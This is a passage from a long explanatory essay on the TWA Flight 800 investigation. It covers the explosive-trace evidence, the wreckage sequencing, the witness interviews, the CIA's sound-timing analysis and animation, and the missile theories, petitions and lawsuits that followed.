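A bomb might not leave a detectable trace, since sea water dissolves the residue, and an aircraft that had carried soldiers and explosives for training detection dogs might have traces without any bomb. In this example, finding a trace triples the odds of a bomb, from 1 to 1 to 3 to 1. The absence of blast damage is much stronger evidence against one, but only once investigators have recovered most of the aircraft. While half of it is still on the seabed, any blast damage may be on that half.

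The scoreboard treated each of the three hits as tripling the odds, which would raise even odds to 27 to 1, or 96 per cent. But a leaking training sample or a contaminated deck could have left more than one of the traces, so the second and third hits should have counted for less than the first. Tobin's objection weakens even the first. A bomb is most likely to leave residue close to the metal it damages, and these traces were on pieces with no blast damage, so each hit should raise the odds by less than a factor of three.

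The initial estimate matters too. Someone who was 90 per cent sure of a bomb in July would still put the probability at about 21 per cent after the same evidence. That may be enough to justify keeping a criminal investigation open, but not telling the public that it was a bomb.

### Where the aircraft broke first

To explain the crash, investigators had to work out which part of the aircraft failed first, as well as rule out a bomb. They began with where the pieces had landed. The first pieces to come off fell nearest to Kennedy airport, because the rest of the aircraft kept flying. They came from the front of the center wing tank and from a ring of fuselage just ahead of it. The nose lay farther along the flight path, and most of the wings, rear fuselage and tail lay beyond that. The breakup had therefore started in or around the tank.

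In December 1996 the NTSB formed a group of its own investigators and representatives of the parties to reconstruct the order of events. They used small V-shaped marks on the broken edges to tell which way a crack had run. Flat skin beside a crack had probably torn early, while the neighbouring pieces were still lined up, and bent skin had probably torn later. When one piece was black with soot and the piece next to it was clean, they had usually separated before the fire reached them.

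The most important marks were just ahead of the tank. The tank's front wall is a beam running across the aircraft, and ahead of it are an empty bay and a second wall, called the front spar. The top of the beam had swung forward and left dents across the back of the spar, so the spar must still have been in place when the beam hit it. The beam had therefore broken first, pushed from inside the tank. Other marks indicated that the tank's roof had bowed upwards by almost an inch at the same moment.

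The group then traced the damage outwards. The front spar bulged on either side of two full water bottles, which together weighed more than 3,000 pounds and held back its middle. It then broke, and cracks ran down into the belly of the aircraft and around a large panel. Experts estimated that this took about 24 milliseconds. The panel fell away, the hole grew, and the nose bent down and came off. The rest of the aircraft flew on in flames for about 34 seconds before the outer wings failed.

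The damage was similar on the left and right sides, which suggested to the group "a very uniform driving force". Gas pressing on all the walls of a tank would cause such even damage, whereas a bomb would do its worst damage in one place. But investigators could not tell from the order of the breaks what had raised the pressure. The NTSB inferred that fuel was the source partly by ruling out high explosives, so it also had to show that fuel could have produced that pressure.

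The National Transportation Safety Board flew a similar 747 from Kennedy airport, measured vapour temperatures in its centre fuel tank, and estimated that the vapour in Flight 800's tank was between 101 and 127 degrees Fahrenheit. Researchers at the California Institute of Technology found that the vapour could burn at temperatures as low as 96.4 degrees under the conditions at the altitude of the explosion. In their tests, the burning vapour reached pressures of 39 to 52 pounds per square inch, above the 20 to 25 at which Boeing calculated the tank's front beam would fail.

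Investigators also blew up the center tank of a retired 747 in England. That test is weaker evidence, because they did it near sea level and used propane, which released more energy than the vapor in Flight 800's tank. A more convincing example is a real accident in May 1990, when an explosion in the center tank destroyed a Philippine Airlines 737 that used the same type of fuel.

### The probable cause

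On 23 August 2000 the NTSB adopted its finding that the probable cause of the TWA Flight 800 crash was an explosion of the center wing tank, after the mix of fuel vapour and air inside it caught fire. The Board could not establish for certain what had ignited the vapour. It thought the likeliest source was a short circuit elsewhere in the aircraft, which had sent too much voltage into the tank along the fuel gauge wiring.

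The Board also named two contributing factors. Designers and regulators had relied on keeping all ignition sources out of fuel tanks, while accepting that the vapour inside might be flammable. The 747 was also designed with heat-producing equipment under the tank and no way to keep the heat out or make the vapour safe.

To find what ignited the vapour in the tank, investigators considered lightning, static electricity, faulty pumps, hot surfaces and a meteorite, which an expert calculated should hit an aircraft once every 59,000 to 77,000 years. They judged each very unlikely. That left the wiring, where they found cracked insulation and poor repairs. But they found similar faults in other airliners, especially older ones, so the faults showed only that a short circuit was possible. The Board could not determine where in the tank the vapour had caught fire.

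The NTSB did not need to know where the spark came from to recommend a remedy, because no spark could have caused the explosion without flammable vapour in the tank. It could therefore send the FAA its recommendations in December 1996, long before it settled on a probable cause.

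## What did the Flight 800 witnesses see, and who was allowed to ask them?

Investigators suspected a missile because people on the shore, in boats and in other aircraft had seen a light move through the sky before a fireball appeared. Nothing in the wreckage pointed to one. In *Witnesses*, his slides for a meeting of the NTSB's Board, Mayer called these accounts the "first and only indication" of a missile attack. For 21 months after the crash, the FBI controlled who could question the witnesses and who could read their accounts.

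### How the FBI took the statements

Agents held about 100 first interviews on each of the three days after the crash. Within about ten days they had spoken to more than 600 of the 755 people whom investigators later listed as possible witnesses, according to the NTSB's *Witness Group Study Report* (2000). This speed was valuable because memory is most accurate soon after an event.

The written records were not as good. Agents took notes and clerks typed up summaries, mostly in the agents' words, which witnesses had no chance to correct. Agents sometimes interviewed married couples together and wrote as if both had seen the same thing. One witness described a red ball rising and then a large fireball. In the summary, the fireball appears "upon impact", but the word "impact" isn't in the interview notes, and the witness hadn't mentioned anything the ball could have hit.

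An FBI agent who had worked on the missile inquiry told the NTSB in September 1998 that, because the bureau suspected a missile, agents tended to write down details relevant to that theory instead of everything a witness had seen. Their suggested questions included "How long did the missile fly?" and whether scorch marks were visible at the launch site.

The NTSB's final report cited an experiment on this kind of question by the psychologists Smith and Ellsworth. People watched a film of a bank robbery, and an interviewer then asked some of them what the second robber's gun looked like, although he had none. Those who believed the interviewer had seen the film were much more likely to describe a gun. Military missile specialists accompanied some of the FBI agents, who would have seemed at least as well informed as that interviewer.

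Leading questions cannot fully explain the missile theory, because the FBI adopted it after hearing the first witnesses. Most of those witnesses never used the word "missile". The bigger problem was that agents often did not ask for the details an accident investigator wants. Many of their summaries do not record compass bearings, heights above the horizon, or the order in which the witness saw and heard things.

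Douglas Matulewich, a deputy inspector in the Suffolk County police, did more careful work for the FBI. In late July he took several witnesses back to where they had been and measured the direction in which they had seen the flare, to find where the FBI should search for a missile. He plotted only the sightings that witnesses could line up with something fixed, such as a flagpole. When the NTSB later drew his eleven lines on a map, eight crossed the area where the rear of the aircraft had fallen. This pattern mildly favours a burning aircraft over a missile, but a five-degree compass error could have moved a line by a mile or so.

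The NTSB announced within days of the crash that it would form its own group to interview witnesses. Normally the parties to the investigation would have taken part. But the criminal investigators wanted to keep the accounts confidential, and the NTSB deferred to them. One NTSB investigator read the FBI's notes and briefed colleagues. In November 1996 the FBI let the NTSB's first witness group read summaries with the names blacked out and hold a limited number of interviews in cooperation with FBI agents. The NTSB then disbanded the group.

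Confidentiality was a good reason to keep Boeing and TWA out of the interviews, but a weaker one for excluding the NTSB's own staff, who could have asked about bearings and times while witnesses still remembered them.

### Dating the explosion by its sound

The CIA's missile analysts eventually reviewed summaries from 244 witnesses. In *The Crash of TWA Flight 800*, an article about his part in this work, Tauss explained how they used sound to work out when people had seen what they described. The principle is the same as counting the seconds between lightning and thunder.

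The aircraft was at 13,800 feet when it exploded. The analysts knew its position because its recorders and radar transponder stopped at that moment. They also knew where many of the witnesses had been. Sound travels at about 1,116 feet per second at sea level and 1,062 in the colder air at 13,800 feet, for an average of 1,089.

A man in a beachfront condominium had watched a fireball split in two and fall into the sea, and had heard loud sounds immediately afterwards. The sound of the explosion needed 49 seconds to reach him:

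49 seconds × 1,089 feet per second = 53,361 feet, or about 10 miles

He heard it just after the pieces hit the water, so the aircraft had exploded about 49 seconds before it hit the water.

A man in a small boat provided another fix. He saw a wing come off at the moment he heard a loud concussion. Sound took 42 seconds to reach his boat, so the wing came off 42 seconds after the explosion. Fuel from the broken wing then burned as a second fireball beside the first, which many other people had noticed. The CIA's full sequence went like this:

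| Seconds after the explosion | What happened | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The center wing tank exploded at 13,800 feet | Recorders and radar |
| 2 to 4 | The front third of the aircraft broke off | NTSB and Boeing engineers |
| About 15 | The rest reached the top of a climb, and a smaller explosion followed | The CIA's reconstruction |
| 42 | The left wing came off, producing two fireballs | The man in the boat |
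| About 49 | The wreckage hit the water | The man in the condominium |

A woman at a marina saw an orange flare rise, dip a little and explode into "two pieces" about ten seconds after she first noticed it. If the two pieces were the two fireballs, she began watching about 32 seconds after the tank had exploded, so the flare could not have caused the explosion and was probably the burning aircraft.

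A witness to a missile strike would have had to see something over 42 seconds before the two fireballs appeared. Tauss wrote that the analysts knew of nobody who had. The analysts were lucky that the sound reached the nearest people on shore at about the time the wreckage reached the sea. If the aircraft had come down two or three miles farther from shore, the sound would have arrived well after the splash, and the result would have been much less conclusive.

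### Does the argument hold?

Critics suggested that people had heard a missile's launch or warhead instead of the fuel tank exploding. Tauss replied that the cockpit voice recorder would probably have picked up a loud noise before the tank exploded, but it recorded only a fraction of a second of noise before it stopped. If people heard something later, such as the second explosion, the aircraft hit the water more than 49 seconds after the first explosion, and the streaks came later still. So 49 seconds is the minimum time between the first explosion and the impact, unless the recorder missed an earlier loud noise.

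He also argued that the sound was too loud for a shoulder-launched missile, whose warhead is about as loud as a hand grenade. This sound shook a 70-ton bridge 11 miles away. The people closest to a launch near the shore would have heard it almost at once, and others much later. Instead, people spread along the coast heard the concussion within five seconds of the debris hitting the water.

The CIA had inferred that the tank was the source of the sound by ruling out the alternatives. Acoustics experts at NASA later tested for the NTSB whether witnesses so far away could have heard a tank explosion. They estimated that the explosion had the energy of about 20 pounds of TNT, and calculated how its sound would have spread through that evening's wind and temperatures. Of the 60 witness positions they could model, even the one where the sound was faintest would probably have been within earshot.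 Their prediction also resembled a measurement of a TNT explosion taken from ten miles away, after they adjusted for its size and height.

Wind would add less than a second to the 49 seconds. The NTSB calculated that sound would travel at 1,074 feet per second against the strongest headwind recorded that evening.

Mistaken memories are a bigger worry. Someone who recalls a bang "just after" a splash may easily be wrong by several seconds. But the timings would have to be wrong by more than half a minute to put the woman's flare before the explosion. The argument depends mostly on people remembering the order of events correctly.

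The timing of the great fireball can also be checked without relying on sound or on witnesses' memory of timing. The last transponder signal from Flight 800 came at 8:31:12. At 8:31:50 David McClaine, the captain of another airliner, Eastwind Flight 507, radioed that he had just seen an explosion, and a second later a US military satellite detected a large source of heat. At 8:32:01, 49 seconds after the last signal, McClaine told the controller that it had gone down to the water. The fireball therefore came more than half a minute after the tank exploded, even if McClaine hesitated a little before calling.

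The CIA was less reliable on individual witnesses. A passenger on USAir Flight 217 saw a small aircraft pass beneath him and then a flare. Tauss wrote that the flare appeared at about the time and place of the explosion. The NTSB's radar study found that the small aircraft, a Navy patrol plane, left the passenger's sight about a second before the explosion, and he had said the flare appeared 15 to 20 seconds after he lost sight of the plane. The study also found that Flight 800 was outside his field of view when it exploded. The two agencies disagreed about what he first saw, but neither placed his flare before the explosion.

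The analysts had also used only a third of the interviews. The Village Voice (2000) pointed out that it was unclear which 244 summaries they had used or how those had been chosen. This matters less than it seems for a claim about what caused the crash, because the timing of the explosion and the fireballs is the same for every witness. But the FBI presented the result as an account of what all the witnesses saw, and the selection matters more for that claim.

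### The animation and the press conference

The analysts realised late on 30 December 1996 that witnesses had probably watched a burning aircraft, and they telephoned the FBI the next morning. In mid-January they decided to make an animated film, because they doubted that a written analysis would convince people without technical training. Senior managers approved the money on 11 February. For some scenes the analysts used video they had shot from where witnesses had stood.

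They briefed the FBI in New York on 6 February and put their findings in writing in March. On 18 June they showed an early version of the film to Kallstrom and about 30 others from the FBI and the Army's missile intelligence centre. Kallstrom saw a more finished version on 22 October and asked to use it. On 18 November 1997 he played the whole film at a national news conference and announced that the FBI was suspending its criminal investigation. The CIA estimated that several hundred million people eventually saw at least part of it.

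Kallstrom later told a television programme that all 244 witnesses had seen events after the tank blew up, but the CIA's analysis had been more careful. Gannon (1997), the agency's deputy director for intelligence, had sent him a paper in which analysts could demonstrate only that most of the accounts described events well after the explosion. The rest were "fully consistent" with a crippled aircraft, which is a weaker finding.

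The NTSB had planned to present information about the witnesses at its public hearing, which chairman James Hall opened in Baltimore on 8 December, less than three weeks later. The FBI objected, and the NTSB left the subject out. The bureau had said it was ready to reopen the case if new information emerged, so it may still have regarded these people as potential trial witnesses.

That would have been a reasonable ground for secrecy if the FBI had not just broadcast its own interpretation of the interviews to the country. The public had now seen the government's explanation but could not hear safety investigators discuss the witness accounts behind it. It was also odd for a criminal investigator to be the first to release a film about the path of the broken aircraft, since working out that path was the NTSB's job.

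### How far did the aircraft climb?

In the film, the burning aircraft loses its nose and climbs several thousand feet. According to Gannon's paper, losing so much weight at the front made the rest of the aircraft pitch up sharply and rise from 13,800 feet to about 17,000. The CIA used this climb to explain a light that had seemed to go up, and that explanation later became the subject of lawsuits.

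The NTSB ran its own simulations of the flight path instead of adopting the CIA's. The Village Voice's *Still Bearing Witness* reported that NTSB investigators agreed that the aircraft had climbed and that some people had mistaken the climb for a rising flare. The investigators added that nobody could have seen the first explosion, because it happened inside an intact aircraft. Flames would have become visible moments later, when the nose fell off.

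The CIA's peak of 17,000 feet looks too high for its own timings. The agency put the aircraft at the top of its climb after about 15 seconds and at a height of about one mile after 42, a fall of some 11,700 feet in 27 seconds. An object dropped in a vacuum would fall almost exactly that far (½ × 32.2 × 27² ≈ 11,700 feet). Because of air resistance, the aircraft could have fallen that far in that time only if its wings or engines were driving it downwards. An earlier or lower peak would fit the timings more easily.

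How high the aircraft climbed matters less than the argument over it suggests. Seen from ten miles away, an aircraft at 13,800 feet is about 15 degrees above the horizon, and one at 17,000 feet is about 18 degrees. Even the full climb the CIA proposed would have raised the light by only three degrees, roughly the width of two fingers at arm's length. That could make a light appear to rise, but not to start from the sea. The calculation of when the explosion happened doesn't use the climb, so it would hold even if the aircraft never climbed.

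In April 1999, members of the NTSB's second witness group pressed two CIA analysts about the rising lights. One analyst said the vast majority of witnesses had seen only the last ten to fifteen seconds of the event. James Walters, who represented the pilots' union, replied that this was "significantly different" from what the group had found. His notes listed about 260 people who had seen something like a firework. Mayer, who chaired the group, said most of them had described it as rising, and their descriptions placed it at the beginning of the event.

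When the Boeing representative asked about the rising streaks, the analyst answered that the CIA's opinion on them did not matter for deciding whether a missile was involved. Bernard Loeb, the NTSB's head of aviation safety, then stepped in to say that explaining them was the Board's task. The analyst's answer was reasonable, because the CIA had set out to test a missile theory. But the CIA had called its film *TWA Flight 800: What Did the Eyewitnesses See?*, and it did not know what many of the eyewitnesses had seen.

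### What the NTSB counted

The FBI finally gave the NTSB the witness summaries in April 1998, again without names. The party system came back into use with the second witness group, which included people from Boeing, TWA, the FAA and two unions. The group decided not to reinterview most of the witnesses, because it thought this unnecessary and because so much time had passed.

The group made one exception, for McClaine, and the changes in his account support their caution. The day after the crash, he estimated that he had watched a light for two or three minutes before it exploded. In March 1999, he said it had been at least two minutes and probably more than five. On the night of the crash, he wrote that he had called the controller immediately, but in 1999 he remembered waiting about ten seconds.

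By 1998 the decision was probably right, but it meant safety investigators never questioned most of the people who had seen the crash. They had to rely on summaries that the group called "poorly suited" to an accident investigation.

Nine readers used a worksheet to review more than 1,500 pages. At least two of them read each account, and they disagreed on at least one key item for 361 of the 755 people. A third reader settled those disagreements. The group checked the accounts of streaks itself and overruled the readers on 92 witnesses. The resulting counts are therefore less exact than they look.

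The group defined a streak of light as an object moving in the sky, such as a point of light, a flare, a firework or a shooting star, that a witness saw before any fireball. It classed people who reported one as streak-of-light witnesses.

| What people reported | Number |
|---|---|
| Seeing or hearing something related to the crash | 736 |
| A fireball | 599 |
| A streak of light | 258 |
| A streak that rose vertically or nearly so | 38 |
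| Seeing where the streak began | 33 |
| A streak that began at the surface or the horizon | 25 (18 at the surface, 7 at the horizon) |
| An aircraft and a separate streak at the same time | 7 |

The group found that most of the streaks were generally consistent with the calculated path of the burning aircraft, but the 38 near-vertical ones were not. Mayer's slides combined the witnesses who reported these with those who reported streaks from the surface or the horizon, 56 people in all, and listed three possible explanations: the crippled aircraft, poor summaries and errors of memory.

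Distance probably explains some of these accounts. To someone 50 miles away in Connecticut, an aircraft at 13,800 feet is only about three degrees above the horizon, so a light there could easily seem to come from the horizon. Distance does not explain what people on the nearest beaches reported. Some of them may have seen real flares, since a fisherman told the FBI there had been a lot of flare activity in the area in the preceding months.

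The seven people who saw an aircraft and a separate streak came closest to describing an attack. One said the streak passed the right side of the aircraft and curved back towards its wing. This witness was more than nine miles away, and the group doubted that anyone could have seen such detail from that distance.

Critics of the official account have preferred an earlier count. Goddard (2001), in *TWA Flight 800 Missile Theory*, quoted the NTSB's first witness study, in which 96 of the 102 people who gave information about the streak's origin (94 per cent) said it came from the surface. In the second study, only 25 people said so, even counting those who said it came from the horizon.

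The two studies are closer in their percentages than in their totals, and in both, most witnesses who gave an origin for the streak put it low. In the second study, 33 of the 258 streak witnesses reported seeing where the streak began, and 25 of those 33 (76 per cent) put the origin at the surface or the horizon.

The totals probably differ because the second group applied a stricter test. In one summary that the NTSB quoted, an agent wrote that a witness thought he had seen something like a flare "travelling from the water toward the sky". The witness may have seen it leave the water, or first noticed it over the water when it was already climbing, so only a lenient reader would count his account as giving a surface origin. The strict count is better for deciding whether anyone saw a launch, but the larger one may better indicate how many people described a light coming up from below.

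Some witnesses also changed their accounts. One told agents in July 1996 that a flare rose straight up from the ocean, but in June 1997 said it started 15 to 20 degrees above the horizon. The NTSB thought that careful questioning had clarified where the flare started. But the aircraft, about 26 miles away, would have been only about six degrees above the horizon, so the new answer was not accurate either.

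Another man, standing on a bridge in Westhampton Beach, first spoke of cheap fireworks coming off the beach. According to the CIA, he later said the light was already in the sky above a house when he noticed it. His line of sight over that house supports the later account, because it met the aircraft's path close to where the aircraft exploded. But the NTSB never received a record of the later interview and had to rely on the CIA's account of it.

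By the summer of 1997, FBI agents knew the CIA's theory when they questioned witnesses, and the NTSB thought the CIA's work had probably prompted some of the late interviews. The research on leading questions applies as much to those interviews as to the ones in which agents asked about a missile.

In April 2000 the NTSB arranged missile firings in Florida to test what people would see. Observers up to 14 miles away all saw the launch as a rapidly rising light. Mayer reasoned that witnesses to an attack on Flight 800 should have seen a fast light first, then a slower one as the burning aircraft flew on, and then the fireball. He said they had described nothing like this, which was a slight overstatement because his own group had found three people, out of 258, who reported two rising streaks. Three is still very few, and the argument does not depend on anyone's estimate of how many seconds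 passed.

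## Why do missile theories about Flight 800 persist?

The missile firings in Florida and the Board's vote on the probable cause four months later did not settle the matter for everyone. In July 2026, thirty years after the crash, The Village Voice published Davey's *Still Looking for Answers on the 30th Anniversary* (2026), which returned to the eyewitness testimony. That same week, Newsday's *Honor TWA Flight 800 victims with the truth* (2026) noted that a lawsuit blaming a military missile was "still winding through the federal courts".

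People who reject the official cause disagree about what brought the plane down. Some blame a missile fired by a terrorist, some a stray missile from a US Navy ship, and some a bomb.

### Terrorists, the Navy or a bomb

The FBI itself suspected a terrorist missile in the first weeks. The idea returned to the news in July 2026, when Earle (2026), in *Egyptian terror group claimed responsibility for downing TWA Flight 800*, reported on an FBI cable from two days after the crash. According to the cable, FBI headquarters had received faxes from Cairo claiming credit for destroying the aircraft. The cable is good evidence that the faxes were sent, but the crash had been in the news for two days by then, and the sentence Earle quoted contains no detail that only an attacker could have known.

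The Navy theory became famous in November 1996, when Pierre Salinger, President Kennedy's former press secretary, announced that he had a document proving a Navy missile had hit the aircraft by accident. The document had already been circulating on the internet. Later advocates include Ray Lahr, a former Navy and airline pilot, and Thomas Stalcup, a physicist. In *What We Now KNOW About TWA Flight 800*, Cashill also claims that the White House directed a cover-up. He made a documentary in 2001 with James Sanders, the writer whom a jury had convicted over the stolen seat fabric.

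By Tobin's estimate, the bomb theory's most important supporters, the FBI's own bomb technicians, had given it up by mid-September 1996. But campaigners for a missile took over its best evidence, the traces of explosive. In Democracy Now!'s *Did U.S. Gov't Lie about TWA Flight 800 Crash?* (2013), Jim Speer, an accident investigator for the pilots' union, said he took a piece of the aircraft to the FBI's field laboratory and watched it test positive. He said agents then told him that the machine often gave false positives. Stalcup added that the piece came from the right wing and that FBI chemists had denied the machine had this problem. The FBI's laboratory report recorded no explosive on any piece of the right wing. Speer's account and the report could both be true, because a quick screening test may detect something that a laboratory cannot confirm.

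Evidence for one of these theories usually counts against the others. If the faxes from Cairo were true, the Navy did not destroy the plane, and if the explosion came from outside the aircraft, there was no bomb on board. Doubters can pool their evidence to argue against the government's explanation, but they have to give some of it up once they argue for a particular cause.

A Navy missile would also have left marks. The SM-2, the ship-launched missile named in the families' lawsuit, has a far bigger warhead than any shoulder-launched missile, so it should have sprayed the aircraft with more fragments. Investigators found no hole made by a high-speed fragment from outside. The CIA's argument that the sound was too loud for a shoulder-launched missile does not rule out a Navy one. But the CIA's timing of the streaks counts against both kinds of missile, because it places the streaks after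 the explosion, too late to have caused it.

### The 2013 petition

Stalcup first asked the NTSB to reconsider its findings in May 2002, and the Board refused in June 2003. He asked again in June 2013 as part of a group led by Hughes, who had since left the NTSB. A month later, the cable channel Epix was due to show *TWA Flight 800*, a documentary by Stalcup and Kristina Borjesson, a former CBS News producer. In the film, Hughes said that the NTSB had ordered him to write a factual report without an analysis. He said his main conclusion would have been that "the explosive forces came from outside the airplane".

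Kallstrom called the claims preposterous and said the investigators had waited for their pensions before speaking up. That was unfair to Hughes, who had publicly criticised the FBI in 1999 while he still worked for the NTSB. Flying's *NTSB Rejects TWA Flight 800 Missile Claim* reports that the NTSB invited reporters to a briefing in front of the rebuilt aircraft but barred Hughes and the other former investigators in the film, and that its staff would not discuss the petition.

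The petitioners' main argument relied on radar data. A radar station receives replies from an airliner's transponder, which identify the plane, and plain echoes, which can come from anything solid. Flight 800's transponder stopped with the explosion, so the radar then received only echoes. The petitioners used a handful of these echoes from the radar at Islip, on Long Island, to argue that debris had moved between a third and a half of a nautical mile south, at right angles to the flight path, in about 8.5 seconds.

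That is an average of about 240 to 360 feet per second, well below the speed of sound. But light debris slows quickly in air, so it must have left the aircraft much faster. Stalcup spoke of a detonation at four times the speed of sound, which burning fuel vapour could not have produced.

The NTSB accepted the petitioners' equations but rejected the measurements that went into them. The petitioners had assumed that the radar's bearings were accurate to 0.044 degrees, but that figure is only the smallest step the equipment could record. The real uncertainty was at least 0.35 degrees for echoes and 0.53 degrees for transponder replies, about ten times what they had assumed. If two successive echoes were less than about half a nautical mile apart, nobody could tell how far the debris had moved between them, or whether it had moved at all.

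A simpler check was to compare radar positions from before the explosion, when Flight 800's transponder still identified it. Some of the eight other radars tracking the aircraft placed it as much as half a nautical mile from where Islip's radar did, which is as far as the debris had supposedly flown. This comparison slightly favors the NTSB, because part of the disagreement probably came from fixed errors that would cancel out within a single radar's readings. But the petitioners had measured from a transponder reply to an echo, and each station picks up the two with separate antennas, so the errors would not have canceled completely. The petitioners also could not know that successive echoes came from the same piece of the disintegrating aircraft.

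The petitioners also produced 20 FBI interview summaries that they said the NTSB had never had. In eight of these, the witness reported a rising light, and in three of those eight, the witness said it came from the ground, the sea or the horizon. The NTSB added all 20 to its totals as if each were a new witness, although it could not check this because the summaries had no names on them.

| What witnesses reported | In the NTSB's 2000 report | With the 20 summaries added |
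|---|---|---|
| A streak of light | 258 of 736 (35%) | 266 of 756 (35.2%) |
| A streak that began at the surface or the horizon | 25 of 258 (9.7%) | 28 of 266 (10.5%) |

The percentages show that the 20 summaries resemble the old ones, but one accurate sighting of a missile would overturn the finding, however many people had seen something else. The NTSB's stronger argument was that none of the 20 witnesses had watched from a new vantage point or described anything substantially different from accounts it had already compared with the wreckage.

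The petitioners gave special weight to a military witness, Major Frederick Meyer, whose evidence they called "very compelling". NTSB staff reread the transcript of his interview, in which Meyer said that he saw a streak of light that resembled a missile in some respects but not in others, and that he had never said it was a missile.

On 2 July 2014 the Board denied the whole petition.

### Where the critics were right

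The NTSB agreed that the petitioners were "technically correct" that its investigation should have had priority over the FBI's, and it accepted their complaint about access to the witnesses.

Other complaints were accurate but had ordinary explanations. While auditing a database of more than 4,600 items against sonar records, videotapes and divers' logs, staff had changed the recorded positions of some wreckage, usually without involving the investigator responsible for those pieces. Hughes may well not have been asked for an analysis, but the NTSB's procedures did not require one from every group.

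One of the 20 summaries described a man who thought he might have photographed a ball of light and offered his film to the FBI. He may be the same witness whose pictures turned out to show a lamp on the ground. To find out, the NTSB asked the FBI for any photographs and video, and in July 2014, eighteen years after the crash, the NTSB was still waiting for an answer. The Suffolk County medical examiner had also never completed the official manner of death for the 230 victims, having said in 1997 that he would wait for the cause of the crash. The NTSB published the cause in 2000, but it had no authority over the death certificates.

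The petitioners' case was much weaker on the cause itself. They claimed about 100 detections of explosive, but the FBI's laboratory had recorded only three. They also pointed to "spike-tooth" fractures, jagged edges that form when metal tears very fast. Barry Shabel, a metallurgist who advised the FBI, had found such fractures on 117 pieces from all over the aircraft. He reasoned that a bomb or missile would have left them clustered around one spot.

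The FBI's misconduct would make a missile strike more likely only if the FBI had removed evidence of one. Keeping the NTSB away from witnesses could have hidden what somebody saw. The families who are suing also allege tampering with metal fragments, but removing fragments would not have removed the holes they made in the fuselage, which engineers from the NTSB, Boeing, TWA and the unions had years to examine.

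### Lawsuits over records

Critics sued the FBI and the NTSB for records. Graeme Sephton, an engineering professor working with some of the families, asked the FBI for forensic records in 1998. The bureau found 21 pages but withheld them, citing an ongoing investigation, although it had suspended its criminal inquiry in November 1997. After Sephton sued, it released those pages and 550 more. He lost his appeal in March 2006, when the court ruled that the FBI had made a reasonable search, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *No additional TWA Flight 800 records will be released* (2006). A court in Washington rejected a similar suit against the NTSB by Accuracy in Media, a media watchdog group, and called the group's belief in further records "mere speculation".

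Lahr did better with his more than 200 requests to the NTSB and the CIA. Courthouse News reported that a district court ruled for him on 26 of the 32 still in dispute. In 2009 an appeals court upheld most of that ruling but let the government withhold the names of eyewitnesses and FBI agents. Stalcup sued the CIA for similar material. According to FindLaw, he obtained 49 more documents, a DVD and 89 partly blacked-out documents during the case. Another appeals court denied him the witnesses' names and the full text of two CIA studies, one on radar tracking and one on the aircraft's flight after the explosion.

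The judges had a fair reason to protect the witnesses, who had not agreed to decades of calls from campaigners and reporters. But the rulings mean outside researchers cannot use the files to find people the NTSB never questioned.

### The families' suit

The Los Angeles Times' *Families of Crash Victims Seek Damages from TWA, Boeing* reported that at least 134 relatives had claims against Boeing and TWA after the FBI suspended its investigation, and that a lawyer for 80 of them said the bureau's withdrawal "clears the path". Some of these families settled with Boeing, TWA and the maker of the fuel system, but later concluded that they had sued the wrong people.

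On 28 June 2022 a group of victims' relatives sued the United States and two weapons manufacturers, Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. The plaintiffs included the families of the captain, Ralph Kevorkian, and of Oliver Krick, a 25-year-old trainee flight engineer. They allege that the Navy was testing an upgraded radar and missile system near busy air routes, that a stray missile hit Flight 800, and that officials covered it up.

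The defendants argued that the families were decades too late. A claim against the federal government normally has to reach the responsible agency within two years. The families replied that the time limit had started running only on 15 April 2021, when Stalcup showed them what he had obtained through his records case. The government answered that the missile theory had been public for years and that the families should have looked into it, although its own agencies had told them the theory was baseless.

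Kelley (2023), in *Memorandum and Order on Motions to Dismiss*, sided with the families on this point for the time being. Angel Kelley, a federal judge in Massachusetts, thought it reasonable for them to have trusted the FBI, the CIA and the NTSB. She refused to dismiss the case but found that her court was the wrong venue, so she ordered a transfer and suggested the Eastern District of New York, which covers Long Island.

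Supporters have treated the ruling as progress, and procedurally it was, but Kelley made no finding about the crash. At that stage a judge has to assume that the allegations are true, so she did not test them. She twice described the official cause as an engine malfunction, which no agency had ever proposed. The only live firing for which she gave a date was in May 1996, two months before the crash. Cashill expected the suit to conclude in 2026, but it was still unresolved that July.

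### Why the doubts have lasted

Suspicion was widespread long before most of these lawsuits. On 14 March 1997 the NBC programme *Dateline* polled 505 Americans, and 48 per cent of them thought there was a government cover-up of what had really brought the aircraft down. Tauss cites the poll in his article on the CIA's work. With a sample of that size, the true figure was probably between 44 and 52 per cent. The question was about a cover-up, so the poll did not measure how many people believed in a missile. *Dateline* also ran the poll in a week when Salinger was back in the news with what he called radar evidence.

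When NBC took its poll, the FBI had already heard the CIA's explanation of the streaks, but the government did not give the public one until November. Some delay was reasonable, since the analysts had not yet put their findings in writing. After they did, the government stayed silent for another seven and a half months, which left the missile as the most familiar explanation of what people had seen.

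In a 1994 experiment on late corrections, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read a series of reports about a warehouse fire. The readers first learned that a storage closet held paint and gas cylinders, and later that the closet had been empty. Many remembered the correction but still blamed the paint and gas when asked about the smoke or the explosions. The correction worked better when it came with another cause, such as arson.

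An experiment that takes an afternoon cannot explain thirty years of disbelief, but it does suggest which parts of the official account would be hardest to accept. The NTSB had a good alternative to a missile as the cause of the crash, but it could not identify the source of the spark with certainty or readily explain 56 of the streaks. Campaigners still focus on these two gaps.

Newsday blamed grief, fear and distrust for the theories, and thought it inevitable that people would suspect sabotage. That is true of the first weeks, but it leaves out how the agencies later earned the distrust by keeping witness accounts out of the NTSB's public hearing and releasing records only after people sued. Some witnesses also told the makers of the 2013 film that FBI agents had bullied them. One said agents had advised her to keep quiet if she wanted to become an American citizen. Nobody has corroborated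 her account. If true, it would be serious misconduct, but it would not be evidence of what she saw in the sky.

Having the CIA explain the sightings did further damage. Stalcup told Democracy Now! that he became involved because of the agency's animation. He was watching television in November 1997 when the CIA's emblem appeared, followed by repeated assurances that there had been no missile. He told his girlfriend, "Must have been a missile." According to Tauss, most responses to the animation were favourable, including those of several victims' relatives, though a few people thought it was part of a cover-up. Without a second poll, nobody can say whether it persuaded more people than it put off.

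Litigation over the animation continued into 2026. Judicial Watch (2026), the conservative legal group that had obtained the cable about the Cairo faxes, sued the CIA after it failed to answer a request dated 25 March for the film's drafts, assumptions, software and peer reviews, along with the agency's correspondence about it. In an article the CIA cleared for release in June 2022, Tauss had already explained why the analysts made the film and how they timed the explosion, but not whether anyone outside the government checked their work before Kallstrom showed the film to the country.

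## Was the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990 a crime or an accident?

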